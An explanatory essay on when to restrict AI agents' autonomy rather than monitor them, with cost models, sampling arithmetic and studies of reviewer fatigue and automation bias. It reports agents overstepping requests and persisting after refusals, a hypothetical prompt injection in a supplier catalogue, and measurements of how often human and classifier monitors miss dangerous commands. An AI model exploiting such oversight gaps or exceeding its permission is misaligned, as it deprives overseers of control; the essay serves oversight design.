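# When reducing AI autonomy is preferable to continuous monitoring of its decisions

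## Autonomy, monitoring and review in AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools. Agents write and run code, fill in web forms, send emails, change bookings and issue refunds. An organisation that uses an agent has to decide how much the agent may do alone. It can let the agent act while a person or another program watches for mistakes, or it can keep certain decisions for people and leave the rest to the agent. It can also combine the two, but both use up the limited time of people who know enough to judge the agent's work.

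### From a goal to a tool call

Most agents combine a large language model (the kind of text-producing AI behind chatbots) with a set of software tools. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer for the research institute Data & Society, describes how such agents work. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and the model interprets it and breaks it into steps. The tools carry out the steps, for instance by searching a database or editing a file. Each use of a tool is known as a tool call. The model can change the plan when it sees the results.

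The model produces only text until a tool runs. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, call the software between that text and the outside world the "harness". The harness holds the agent's permissions, runs or blocks its tool calls and keeps the record. An organisation can therefore restrain an agent by changing what the harness will execute, without changing the model.

An agent can make errors when it turns a goal into a plan or a plan into actions. Passi and Singh call the difference between what the user asked for and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap", and they expect better agents to narrow it but not close it.

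People have long handed tasks to machines, but Passi and Singh argue that with an agent they also hand over discretion, the judgement about which procedure to follow. For example, a customer tells an online shop that an $80 kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The shop allows refunds "within 30 days", and the customer ordered the kettle 33 days ago but received it 27 days ago. A conventional refund script would apply whichever date its programmer had picked. An agent has to decide which date counts, whether to ask for a photo and whether to offer a replacement before calling the payment tool. Checking that the right amount was paid would not catch a wrong answer to any of those questions. Passi and Singh found the same problem in a biology laboratory, where an agent used an unacceptable method to reach an acceptable number.

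A user who gives an AI agent one instruction usually delegates several smaller decisions with it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's own coding agent. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as done, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. One prompt led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Where the agent made over 80% of the planning decisions, the average rose to about 16 actions. The exact shares should be treated with some caution because they depend on a model's reading of transcripts, and coding may not resemble other work.

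### Autonomy as a setting

An agent's autonomy is the range of decisions it may carry out without a person's prior consent. Whoever deploys the agent sets that range. Autonomy is separate from ability, so a simple program that runs unattended all night has more autonomy than a very capable agent that has to ask before every action.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, builds its account on this separation. It defines autonomy slightly more broadly, as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without user involvement, and it counts light supervision as involvement. The narrower definition, based on prior consent, makes it easier to compare monitoring an agent with restricting it, because a supervisor who only monitors an agent takes no decisions away from it.

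Feng and colleagues describe five levels, each named after the role that remains for the user.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request; may suggest actions but waits for approval | Plans and runs the whole task |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and works on its share of the tasks | Edits the plan and takes over any task at any time |
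| 3 | Consultant | Plans and works for long stretches, and asks for advice and preferences | Comments, pauses the agent and requests changes, but may have no way to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it hits an obstacle it cannot resolve or an action that needs a signature | Approves, refuses, or supplies a password |
| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision and works around obstacles | Reads the activity log and can shut the agent off |

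To show that an agent's level of autonomy is not determined by its ability, they describe one imagined agent at all five levels, with the same model, tools and computer. At each level, the user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. When a level 2 agent finds an article behind a paywall, it tells the user, who decides whether to get access. A level 4 agent asks for a password if it finds a login screen and otherwise skips what it cannot open. Before writing the report, a level 3 agent may ask what the user wants from it, while a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it.

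Feng and colleagues suggest level 1 for high-stakes work that needs expertise, and level 4 for work with many low-stakes decisions. They find level 5 hard to justify in most cases. The exceptions are sealed test environments, where mistakes cannot reach the outside world, and tasks so complex that a person who steps in makes the result worse. The second exception means that reducing autonomy can make work less accurate as well as slower. These suggestions are based on reasoning, not on a trial comparing error rates across the levels.

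Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it. Agency depends heavily on tools. A program that can call only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has low agency and high autonomy, while an agent with many tools that keeps consulting its user has more agency and less autonomy. An organisation can therefore require consent for an action or remove the tool that makes the action possible. Both steps reduce autonomy in the prior-consent sense, because they leave the agent fewer decisions that it can carry through alone.

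*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) treats autonomy as the joint result of the model, the user and the product, rather than something the designer alone sets. Claude Code makes users approve each action by default, but they can switch to automatic approval. New users did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The agent also stops on its own to ask questions. The study gives some support to the view that a model's ability alone does not determine its autonomy. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest uninterrupted stretches of work (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth, without the jumps at each new model release that one would expect if ability alone drove it.

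The two views are compatible if the deployer's choice sets an upper limit on the agent's autonomy. The deployer decides what the agent may do without consent and whether users may waive that consent. Users and the model then determine how much of the permitted autonomy the agent uses. An organisation that lets its employees turn off approval has in practice accepted the higher level of autonomy for much of the work.

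### Gathering, analysing, choosing, acting

The five roles describe a person's relation to the whole of an agent's work. An older paper, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), instead divides a system's work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. The model was meant to provide an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate, and how far. Designers can set each function separately, anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic.

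For the kettle, gathering means finding the order, the delivery date and the policy. Analysis means working out whether the claim falls within 30 days. A person or a system then chooses between a refund, a replacement and a refusal, and the shop pays any refund. The shop could automate everything except the choice, which an employee would make. In this arrangement, called prepare-and-decide, the agent gathers, drafts or plans, and a person makes the decision.

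Parasuraman and colleagues would judge such a design first by its effect on human performance, then by the automation's reliability and the severity of the consequences. Human performance comes first because automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. An employee who once handled refunds from start to finish now reads case files that an agent has assembled, which may call for different skills.

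The four functions are also harder to separate in an agent than they might appear in the model. An agent that gathers information chooses which records to open and what to leave out of the file, so the employee who makes the final decision relies on those choices.

### One refund under four kinds of supervision

People can supervise an agent before, during or after its work. Steering means setting the agent's goals, instructions and limits before it starts. An approval gate requires the agent to stop until a person approves a single action. Under continuous monitoring, the agent acts on its own while a person or program watches and can intervene. An audit is a review of the record after the work is done.

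Passi and Singh count approval points as part of real-time monitoring because both happen while the agent is running. They are worth distinguishing, since an agent at an approval point waits until someone responds, whereas under continuous monitoring its action goes ahead even if nobody does.

**Steering.** The shop's manager writes the rules before any customer complains. The manager might instruct the agent to count the 30 days from delivery and set the payment tool to block any refund above $100. Passi and Singh call the instruction "guidance" and the hard limit "configuration". The agent can misread guidance, but the payment tool will block a $150 refund whatever the agent decides. The manager can stop whole classes of refund this way, but doesn't yet know about the kettle. If the rules don't mention late parcels, the agent will decide on its own how to handle them, and the limit won't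 block an $80 refund.

With **an approval gate**, the agent looks up the order, reads the policy and prepares an $80 refund, but the harness holds the payment until an employee answers. The employee can therefore stop the whole transaction before any money leaves the shop's account. How much this protects the shop depends on what the employee sees. Shi and DiFranzo want this kind of checkpoint to show the exact order, the amount and the restrictions that apply, and warn that a bare request to proceed may leave out too much. Here the employee would need both dates, because a summary that called the claim eligible under the 30-day policy would hide the one judgement worth checking. The customer has to wait for approval, and every case takes the employee a few minutes.

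Under continuous monitoring, the agent pays as soon as it reaches a decision, while an employee follows a live feed of its actions. To stop a payment, the employee has to step in after the agent reads the policy and before it calls the payment tool, which may leave a second or two. The feed is more useful for later refunds, because an employee who notices that the agent is counting from the wrong date can pause it before it handles the rest of the morning's complaints.

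**Audit.** On Friday an employee reads the records of some of the week's refunds, too late to stop any of them. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a mistaken change to a shopping cart is easy to reverse, but an issued refund may require compensation. The shop would have to ask the customer for the money back or write it off. An audit can still find an error that nobody could have caught in a second or two, and the manager can correct the rules for the following week. But reading the records may be slow. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

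Public descriptions of AI agents cover monitoring far more often than ways to stop an agent from acting. Shi and DiFranzo coded 63 research papers and technical or policy documents for the controls they described. Of these, 37 clearly described monitoring or records of the agent's actions, 6 clearly described a checkpoint before a consequential action, and 2 clearly described a way to recover afterwards. The sample is hand-picked, one person did the main coding, and the systems may have unpublished controls, so the counts cannot show how common such checkpoints are. But an organisation choosing an agent will probably find it easier to learn what the product logs than what would stop the agent from acting.

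### Watching the agent or deciding in its place

It would be a mistake for the shop to require approval for every action. Passi and Singh note that agents lose much of their practical value if users have to review everything they do. Anthropic goes further and advises policymakers against requiring such approval, arguing that it creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. In its data, experienced users of Claude Code approved fewer actions one by one but interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a sign of active monitoring and holds that the ability to intervene when it matters is what's important.

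That position depends on how likely the watcher is to notice an error in time to stop it. Anthropic's interruption rates do not establish this likelihood, because they leave out the errors that users let through. They also come from software work, where people can test a result before they release it. The kettle refund leaves no time for such a test. Shi and DiFranzo would concentrate human attention before actions that are consequential or hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, and when an action affects people other than the one who delegated it.

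Suppose the shop can spare one employee for an hour a day. The employee could spend it watching as many of the agent's refunds as possible, or could handle every refund above $50 while the agent pays the smaller ones unmonitored. Reserving the larger refunds for the employee makes some customers wait, uses less of the agent's ability, and leaves small mistakes until Friday's audit. When is it still the better use of the hour?

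## How much oversight can be afforded

In an hour a day, the shop's employee can check 20 refunds at three minutes each. If the agent handles 200 refunds a day, checking all of them would take ten hours. The shop would need nine more hours a day from people who know its refund policy, or it would have to let 180 refunds through unchecked. For any agent, the daily hours needed to check every action equal the number of actions per day times the minutes per review, divided by 60. This total can then be compared with the reviewer hours available.

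An organisation with too few reviewers to check every action can hire more, review faster, check only some of the actions or have the agent do less. Hiring takes time when the work needs expertise, and faster reviews tend to miss more. Checking only some of the actions is cheapest, but how well it works depends on how often the error being checked for occurs.

### What a sample can find

Suppose a fraction p of the agent's actions contain a certain error, and a reviewer checks n actions at random. Each checked action is free of the error with probability 1 − p, so all n are free of it with probability (1 − p)^n. The reviewer therefore finds at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

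If the shop's agent counts the 30 days from the wrong date in 5% of refunds, a day's 20 random checks have a 64% chance of finding at least one of these errors. After five days and 100 checks, the chance is over 99%, so the manager will almost certainly learn about the problem within a week and can then correct the rules.

If an error affects one refund in 1,000, 100 random checks have less than a 10% chance of finding it. A 95% chance takes about 3,000 checks, or 150 working days at 20 a day. Finding no errors in a sample also doesn't rule out a higher error rate. If the agent gets 1% of refunds wrong, which is about two a day at 200 refunds a day, 300 random checks still have about a 5% chance of finding no errors.

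These figures are correct only if the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. If the reviewer catches only 60% of them, p in the formula becomes 0.6p and the required sample grows by two-thirds.

Sampling works because errors repeat. The shop loses some money on the first few wrong refunds, but finding one lets it prevent the rest. Sampling offers little protection against a single ruinous action. If one of the day's 200 refunds would bankrupt the shop, a random sample of 20 has a one in ten chance of including it, and if the employee is auditing refunds already paid, the money will be gone by the time they find it.

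### Why checking may not get cheaper as fast as doing

Agents' work is getting cheaper, so organisations will probably have more of it to check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models what happens when the cost of checking does not fall at the same rate. It assigns each task a cost to automate and a cost to verify. The cost to automate is the task's complexity divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge, so it falls as either of those grows. The cost to verify is an expert's wage multiplied by the feedback delay and divided by the expert's experience.

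The feedback delay is the time until it is known whether the outcome was right. It can range from milliseconds for a coding error to years for a venture capital investment. Catalini and colleagues count this delay as a cost because somebody remains liable for an undetected error in the meantime. In their formula, a wrong payment discovered only at the annual audit has a cost to verify about 52 times that of one the supplier reports within a week, even if both take three minutes to read. Their cost to verify is therefore broader than review cost, which covers only the time, money and delay spent on the check itself.

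More computing power lowers the cost to automate but not the cost to verify. Experience lowers the cost to verify, because experts can often foresee how a decision will turn out, but experienced people charge more. If their wages rise faster than their speed, checking becomes more expensive. People gain much of their experience from routine work, which agents are taking over. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop" and expect it to shrink the future supply of competent reviewers.

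Tasks fall into four zones, depending on whether they are cheap to automate and whether they are affordable to verify. A task is cheap to automate if the agent costs less than the wage of the person who would otherwise do it. It is affordable to verify if checking it costs less than the verification budget, which is the most an organisation would pay for the check.

| | Affordable to verify | Too costly to verify |
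|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Costly to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Early commercial AI was mostly in the first zone, since people can judge a chat reply, a picture or a few lines of code in seconds. As computing gets cheaper, tasks move from the bottom row to the top. Tasks that are too expensive for anyone to check enter the Runaway Risk Zone, where a firm can still profit from using the agent because others bear part of the eventual harm. Catalini and colleagues propose a cap on deployment here. They multiply the volume of agent work by the share that people cannot reliably verify and by a measure of how far the agents depart from human intent, and the result must stay within a fixed risk budget. Under this cap, a firm that halves the unverified share may run twice as much agent work.

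The model is theoretical, and Catalini and colleagues did not estimate where real tasks fall. It also sharply divides tasks into those people can verify and those they can't, whereas most reviewers catch some errors and miss others. The widening gap depends on the assumption that better records and tools will not shorten feedback delays as quickly as computing gets cheaper, which could be wrong.

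### Review queues in practice

Some of the clearest measurements come from software development, where human approval of changes was common before AI agents arrived. Developers propose changes to shared code through pull requests, which another developer normally reviews before they are merged. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 data from the software vendor Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, the average request was 154% larger, and review time rose by 91%. If review time means working time per request, total review work nearly quadrupled (1.98 × 1.91 ≈ 3.8), but if it includes time spent in a queue, part of the rise is delay. The same teams completed only 21% more tasks, and their organisations did not release software measurably faster or more reliably. Teams that use AI heavily may differ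 from others in other ways, so AI may not account for the whole difference.

Developers describe a similar strain. Most respondents to the survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reported more pull requests since AI-written ones became common. Interviewees in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) linked the number and size of AI-assisted pull requests to shallow or missed reviews. Some now spend longer working out what a change is for, because the person who submitted it may only be passing the reviewer's comments to an agent. However, developers surveyed for the same study did not report a significant change in the preventable quality problems that authors leave in code. The extra burden seems to come more from volume and missing context than from carelessness.

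Overloaded reviewers also get worse at finding errors. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises research in which reviewers under time pressure inspected changes hastily, missed more defects and left some requests unreviewed. Reviewers also found fewer defects in large changes. If an organisation keeps its approval gate while the queue grows, its reviewers may therefore still approve every action but catch a smaller share of the errors.

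Anthropic's study of its own staff, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), found that by August, agents in interactive sessions worked six hours for every hour employees worked. It describes human attention as the bottleneck for the agents' output. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

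*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026), a software engineer's commentary, gives the report's estimates by department. Reading a week of agent output would take a person 12 hours in marketing, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance and 424 in engineering and research. The estimates assume a reading speed of 250 words per minute, so the last figure represents more than six million words. An engineer who spent a 40-hour week only reading would get through about 9% of it. Much of the output is presumably intermediate work that nobody needs to read, but reading is only the first part of checking the rest.

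Employees respond with what the report calls "meta-work", such as building tools to see what agents are doing and monitoring their progress. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, states that this work grew from 10% to 22%. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) describes the 22% as a share of employees' time and says Anthropic derived it from summaries of chats. The figure is probably best treated as a rough estimate of the effort of managing agents, only some of which is review.

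Meanwhile, the agents spend much of their time idle. PyTorchKR reports that about 80% of interactive session time is spent waiting for human input. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, instead gives the figure as 80% of session delays. Hochstein supports the first reading, writing that the agents wait longer than they work, but also notes that the report does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs little in itself, but the delay does harm when a customer or colleague needs the result.

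Anthropic sells these agents, and Bot Mutiny relays outside researchers' doubts about the motives behind the report. A company that has rebuilt its work around agents is also not a typical employer. The report offers some evidence that limited attention has not ruined the work. According to PyTorchKR, engineers deleted or reversed agent-written code no more often than code written by people, though they could reverse only the errors they noticed.

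### Comparing the cost of watching with the cost of deciding

If reviewer hours are scarce, an organisation needs a way to decide where to use them. One approach is to compare the expected cost of an action under continuous monitoring with its expected cost under prepare-and-decide. The comparison needs eight quantities. The table gives invented values for a company whose agent pays 1,000 supplier invoices a day.

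| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Probability that the agent's payment is wrong | 1% |
| L | Average loss from a wrong payment | $4,000 |
| m | Cost of monitoring one payment | $0.50 |
| d | Share of errors that monitoring detects | 0.5 |
| s | Share of the loss that the company averts once monitoring has detected an error | 0.3 |
| r | Cost of a person's review | $3 (three minutes) |
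| w | Cost of the delay while the payment waits | $1 |
| q | Share of errors that the person detects | 0.6 |

Without any oversight, each payment carries an expected loss of pL, or $40. Monitoring detects a share d of the errors, but the agent has already sent the money and the company recovers only a share s of it. It therefore averts a share ds of the expected loss, and the total cost of a monitored payment is

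m + pL(1 − ds).

A person who decides before the payment goes out prevents the whole loss from every error they detect. The total cost is then

r + w + pL(1 − q).

Subtracting one from the other shows that less autonomy is cheaper when

pL(q − ds) > r + w − m.

The left side is the additional loss the person prevents, and the right side is the additional cost of involving them. In the example, q − ds is 0.45 and r + w − m is $3.50, so it is worth having a person decide on any payment with an expected loss above about $7.78.

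Reversibility strongly affects that threshold. If the company could recover every wrong payment in full once it noticed the error, s would be 1 and the threshold would rise to $35. If it could recover nothing, the threshold would fall to $5.83. The reviewer's detection rate matters even more. When q is no higher than ds, the reviewer prevents no more of the loss than the monitor would, so a review that costs more than monitoring is not worth the extra money, however high the stakes.

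The comparison assumes that the agent makes the same number of errors under both arrangements and that the person adds none. m, r and w must include the cost of false alarms and of the work that Shi and DiFranzo expect to move elsewhere when people stop supervising each step, such as defining the agent's authority beforehand and repairing the results afterwards. An organisation that counts only the price of the monitoring software in m will underestimate the cost of autonomy. The formulas also use averages, which suit a company that can absorb its worst single loss. A company that can't should give rare, very large losses more weight than they get in an average.

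### A thousand payments a day

With these values, monitoring costs $0.50 + $40 × 0.85, or $34.50 a payment. Full review costs $4 + $40 × 0.4, or $20. Over 1,000 payments, the company would save $14,500 a day by having people decide. But 1,000 reviews of three minutes each take 50 hours, and the company has 15. (Assume that the 50 cents for monitoring pays for software and separate on-call staff, so that monitoring uses none of those hours.)

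The company could keep the approval step but review each payment faster. Fifteen hours spread over 1,000 payments leaves 54 seconds for each, which lowers the review cost to $0.90. If the detection rate fell to 13.6%, a rate researchers have measured among people watching an AI, the total cost would be $1.90 + $40 × 0.864, or about $36.46 a payment, which is more than monitoring alone. Applying that rate to hurried invoice checks is an assumption. Hurried review would also delay every payment and use all the reviewers' time. It would cost less than monitoring alone only if it caught more than 18.5% of the errors.

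The company would do better to spend the same 15 hours reviewing fewer payments properly. Even if it picks 300 at random and monitors the other 700, its daily cost falls to $30,150.

It can do better still if the risk is concentrated. Suppose 15% of the payments account for 90% of the expected loss, perhaps because they are large or go to new bank accounts. Those 150 payments account for $36,000 of the $40,000. Reviewing them costs $600, including the delay, and leaves $14,400 of expected loss. Monitoring the other 850 costs $425 and leaves $3,400. The total is $18,825 a day, less than the cost of reviewing everything.

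| Arrangement | Reviewer hours a day | Expected cost a day |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor every payment | 0 | $34,500 |
| Review every payment in 54 seconds | 15 | $36,460 |
| Review 300 random payments, monitor the rest | 15 | $30,150 |
| Review every payment in three minutes | 50 | $20,000 |
| Review the riskiest 150, monitor the rest | 7.5 | $18,825 |

Selective review beats full review because the other 850 payments have an expected loss of about $4.71 each, below the $7.78 at which a person's decision pays for itself. The company should leave those payments to the agent even if it could hire unlimited reviewers. It could use its spare seven and a half hours to spend six minutes instead of three on each risky payment. That would cost another $450 a day and pay for itself if it raised the detection rate by more than 1.25 percentage points, ignoring any further delay.

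All of this depends on identifying risky payments before anyone reviews them. If the chosen 150 carried less than about 83% of the expected loss, full review would be cheaper for a company that had the staff. It is uncertain whether sorting can work that well, but *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* offers a comparison from software. In this 2026 study of 33,707 pull requests written by agents, a model using simple cues such as file types and the size of the change captured 69% of the high-effort requests within a review budget of 20%. Effort is not the same as loss, but if the company could sort its payments equally well by expected loss, selective review would cost about $22,780 a day. That is more than full review, but it needs 10 reviewer hours instead of 50 and still costs far less than monitoring alone.

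### When one error leads to more

The payments example treats each error as separate, but one error by an agent can lead to many others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a manufacturer's purchasing agent reads a supplier's catalogue page containing a hidden instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent obeys and buys at 20% above the market price forty times before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misread one page would have placed one bad order.

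Their model looks for the best share of actions to leave to the agent. Let a be that share, c_r the cost of reviewing one action, h the expected harm of an unreviewed action and β the strength with which errors spread. The expected cost per action is

T(a) = c_r(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa).

The first term is the cost of reviewing the actions that the agent doesn't take alone. The second is the harm from the rest, and it grows faster than a because unreviewed errors build on one another. Setting the slope of T to zero gives the cheapest share:

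a* = (c_r − h)/(2βh).

If errors do not spread, β is zero, and the organisation should review every decision when h exceeds c_r and none when h is lower. If errors do spread, it should still review every decision when h exceeds c_r, but when h is lower, reviewing only some decisions can be cheapest.

Darapaneni and colleagues illustrate the formula with β = 1.5. For an agent whose expected harm per action is 0.8 of the review cost, the best autonomy share is 0.08, so people should review almost every action. For a low-stakes agent, they put the harm at a third of the review cost and report a best share of 0.78. That share fits a ratio of 0.3. For exactly a third, the formula gives 0.67, which means reviewing a third of the actions rather than about a fifth. At this β, full autonomy has the lowest total cost once the harm is a quarter of the review cost or less, so their statement that full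 autonomy is not worthwhile when harm is below review cost is too strong.

A more serious limitation is that reviewed actions cause no harm in the model, which is true only if review is perfect. Suppose reviewers catch only a share q of the errors, and the errors they miss do not spread. The best share of actions to leave unreviewed is then (c_r − qh)/(2βh). With q at 0.6, it rises from 0.67 to 0.80 for the agent whose harm is a third of the review cost, and from 0.08 to 0.22 for the agent whose harm is 0.8 of the review cost. Imperfect review therefore makes more autonomy worthwhile. It has the same effect in the payments example, but the stakes there are high enough that the best share is still zero.

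The basic formula also places no limit on reviewers' time, so Darapaneni and colleagues add a separate rule that the number of reviews can't exceed what the staff can handle. An organisation that reaches this limit has to buy more capacity or accept the remaining loss. For the company with 15 hours, at least 70% of payments go out without a proper review, whatever the formula's result. Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that an organisation should set autonomy separately for each class of action. Separating the 150 risky payments from the other 850 is an example of this.

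Information security offers a guide to the overall budget. Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, the best level of spending never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. Reviewing every payment costs $4,000 a day against an expected loss of $40,000, or 10%, which is well below that ceiling. But the ceiling assumes that each further dollar buys less protection than the last, which may not hold for a review with a fixed price. For a payment with an expected loss of $8, a $4 review costs half the expected loss and is still ten cents cheaper overall than monitoring. The 37% figure may be useful as a warning sign, but it should not decide individual cases.

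Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has estimated the model's parameters for a real agent. They suggest that readers log an agent's actions for a week, mark each one as reviewed or unreviewed and as correct or harmful, and calculate the values from the log. That could work for common errors, but it could miss rare ones. The refund agent, at 200 refunds a day, would produce about 1,000 records in a working week, and an error that affects one refund in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in them.

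## Why people watching an AI miss its errors

Human review is worthwhile only if reviewers catch enough of the agent's mistakes. The payments example used an invented catch rate of 60%. In studies where researchers planted faulty code, dangerous commands or unrequested actions in agents' work, people caught between about 14% and 60% of them. People miss errors partly because of how human attention works and partly because of how the agent presents its work.

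### Long watches and rare faults

In the 1940s the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why radar operators missed signals. In his Clock Test, people watched a simulated radar display for two hours and reported the occasional signal. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly for the rest of the watch.

Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operators instead of eliminating them. The machine takes over the routine work, and the operator has to watch for rare faults, which people do badly. A 2020 blog post about the paper, also titled *Ironies of automation*, quotes her view that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Mackworth's result does not support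 so strong a claim, since a watcher who has lost 10% of their accuracy still catches most of what they caught at the start.

Bainbridge also noted that operators need time to understand a situation before they can take over. Some came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to learn what the process was doing. An operator who had to act at once had very little information to go on. The shop employee who watches the live feed of refunds is in that position all day, with a second or two to understand each case.

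An agent logs actions almost constantly, and nearly all of them are harmless. If 1% of its payments are wrong, a reviewer sees 99 correct ones for each error. The reviewer often has other work too, and *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research showing that people monitor automation less closely when busy with other tasks.

### Work that looks finished

People who are paying attention can still let an error through. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested for a similar tendency in 36 people, who each completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks. The instructions had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functionality.

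In the first round of three tasks, participants fixed 10 of 36 such defects, or 28%. Most didn't suspect they had missed anything. Over both rounds, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they had left the defect in place. An organisation therefore learns little by asking its reviewers how sure they are. The time they spent was a better sign of whether they had fixed the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they had and 5.8 minutes on those where they hadn't, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

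People are tempted to stop looking for errors once a check passes. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers who oversee agents treat test results as guarantees that the code is correct. Developers who did this in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment would have missed every silent defect. Experts in other fields, including physicians, also rely too much on AI advice.

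### Approval fatigue

An agent waits at an approval gate for as long as the person wants, but the person may not use that time to review the request. People tend to scrutinize requests less as they pile up, which is called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. But many users have stopped reviewing. By June 2026, about 48% of active users of the command-line version had set a standing rule that let the agent run practically any command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

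*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, automatic approval let the agent's actions through without a prompt. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, which even a well-rested reviewer could not see from the prompt.

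Scrutiny may also decline over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' pull requests. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each reviewer's record to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between reviewers' first tenth of reviews and their last tenth. The requests stayed about the same size, and approval of human-written requests in the same repositories fell over the period.

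Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting as closely. But comments don't measure inspection directly. Reviewers have less to comment on when code needs no changes, so better code would produce the same two trends. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality over time and acknowledge that the agents may have improved.

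A high approval rate is hard to interpret for the same reason. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Refusing can also seem pointless. One interviewee turned down several requests, but the agent kept trying another way. To distinguish fatigue from justified trust, researchers need cases where they already know the request should be refused.

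### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic created such cases in the same August study. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run either way.

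The testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. A classifier, a program that checks each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed only 6 that testers had refused.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
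| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped only slightly, from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught 5% of the 116 commands that got past the classifier, compared with 15% of those it blocked, so the two seem to have missed some of the same things.

Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The classifier's detection rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the drop comes from comparing different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have always clicked faster. The early figure is probably still the more striking one, because more than four in five testers approved the command before fatigue had much time to build up.

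The testers could have been careless because they had no code of their own to lose, or more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic found a pattern similar to the experiment's in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users had chosen the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

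Anthropic also built the classifier it was testing, and announced the result in the post that made the classifier the default. Using an outside vendor reduces the risk of bias but does not remove it. The post gives no false-alarm rate for either people or the classifier in the experiment, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The comparison between people and the classifier is therefore less certain than the finding that people missed most of the commands.

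That detection rate is specific to its study. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people without software backgrounds approved or denied each of 18 actions in an assistant's simulated day. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants blocked 59.6% of these. The figure rises to 68% without a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most participants allowed and some may have welcomed.

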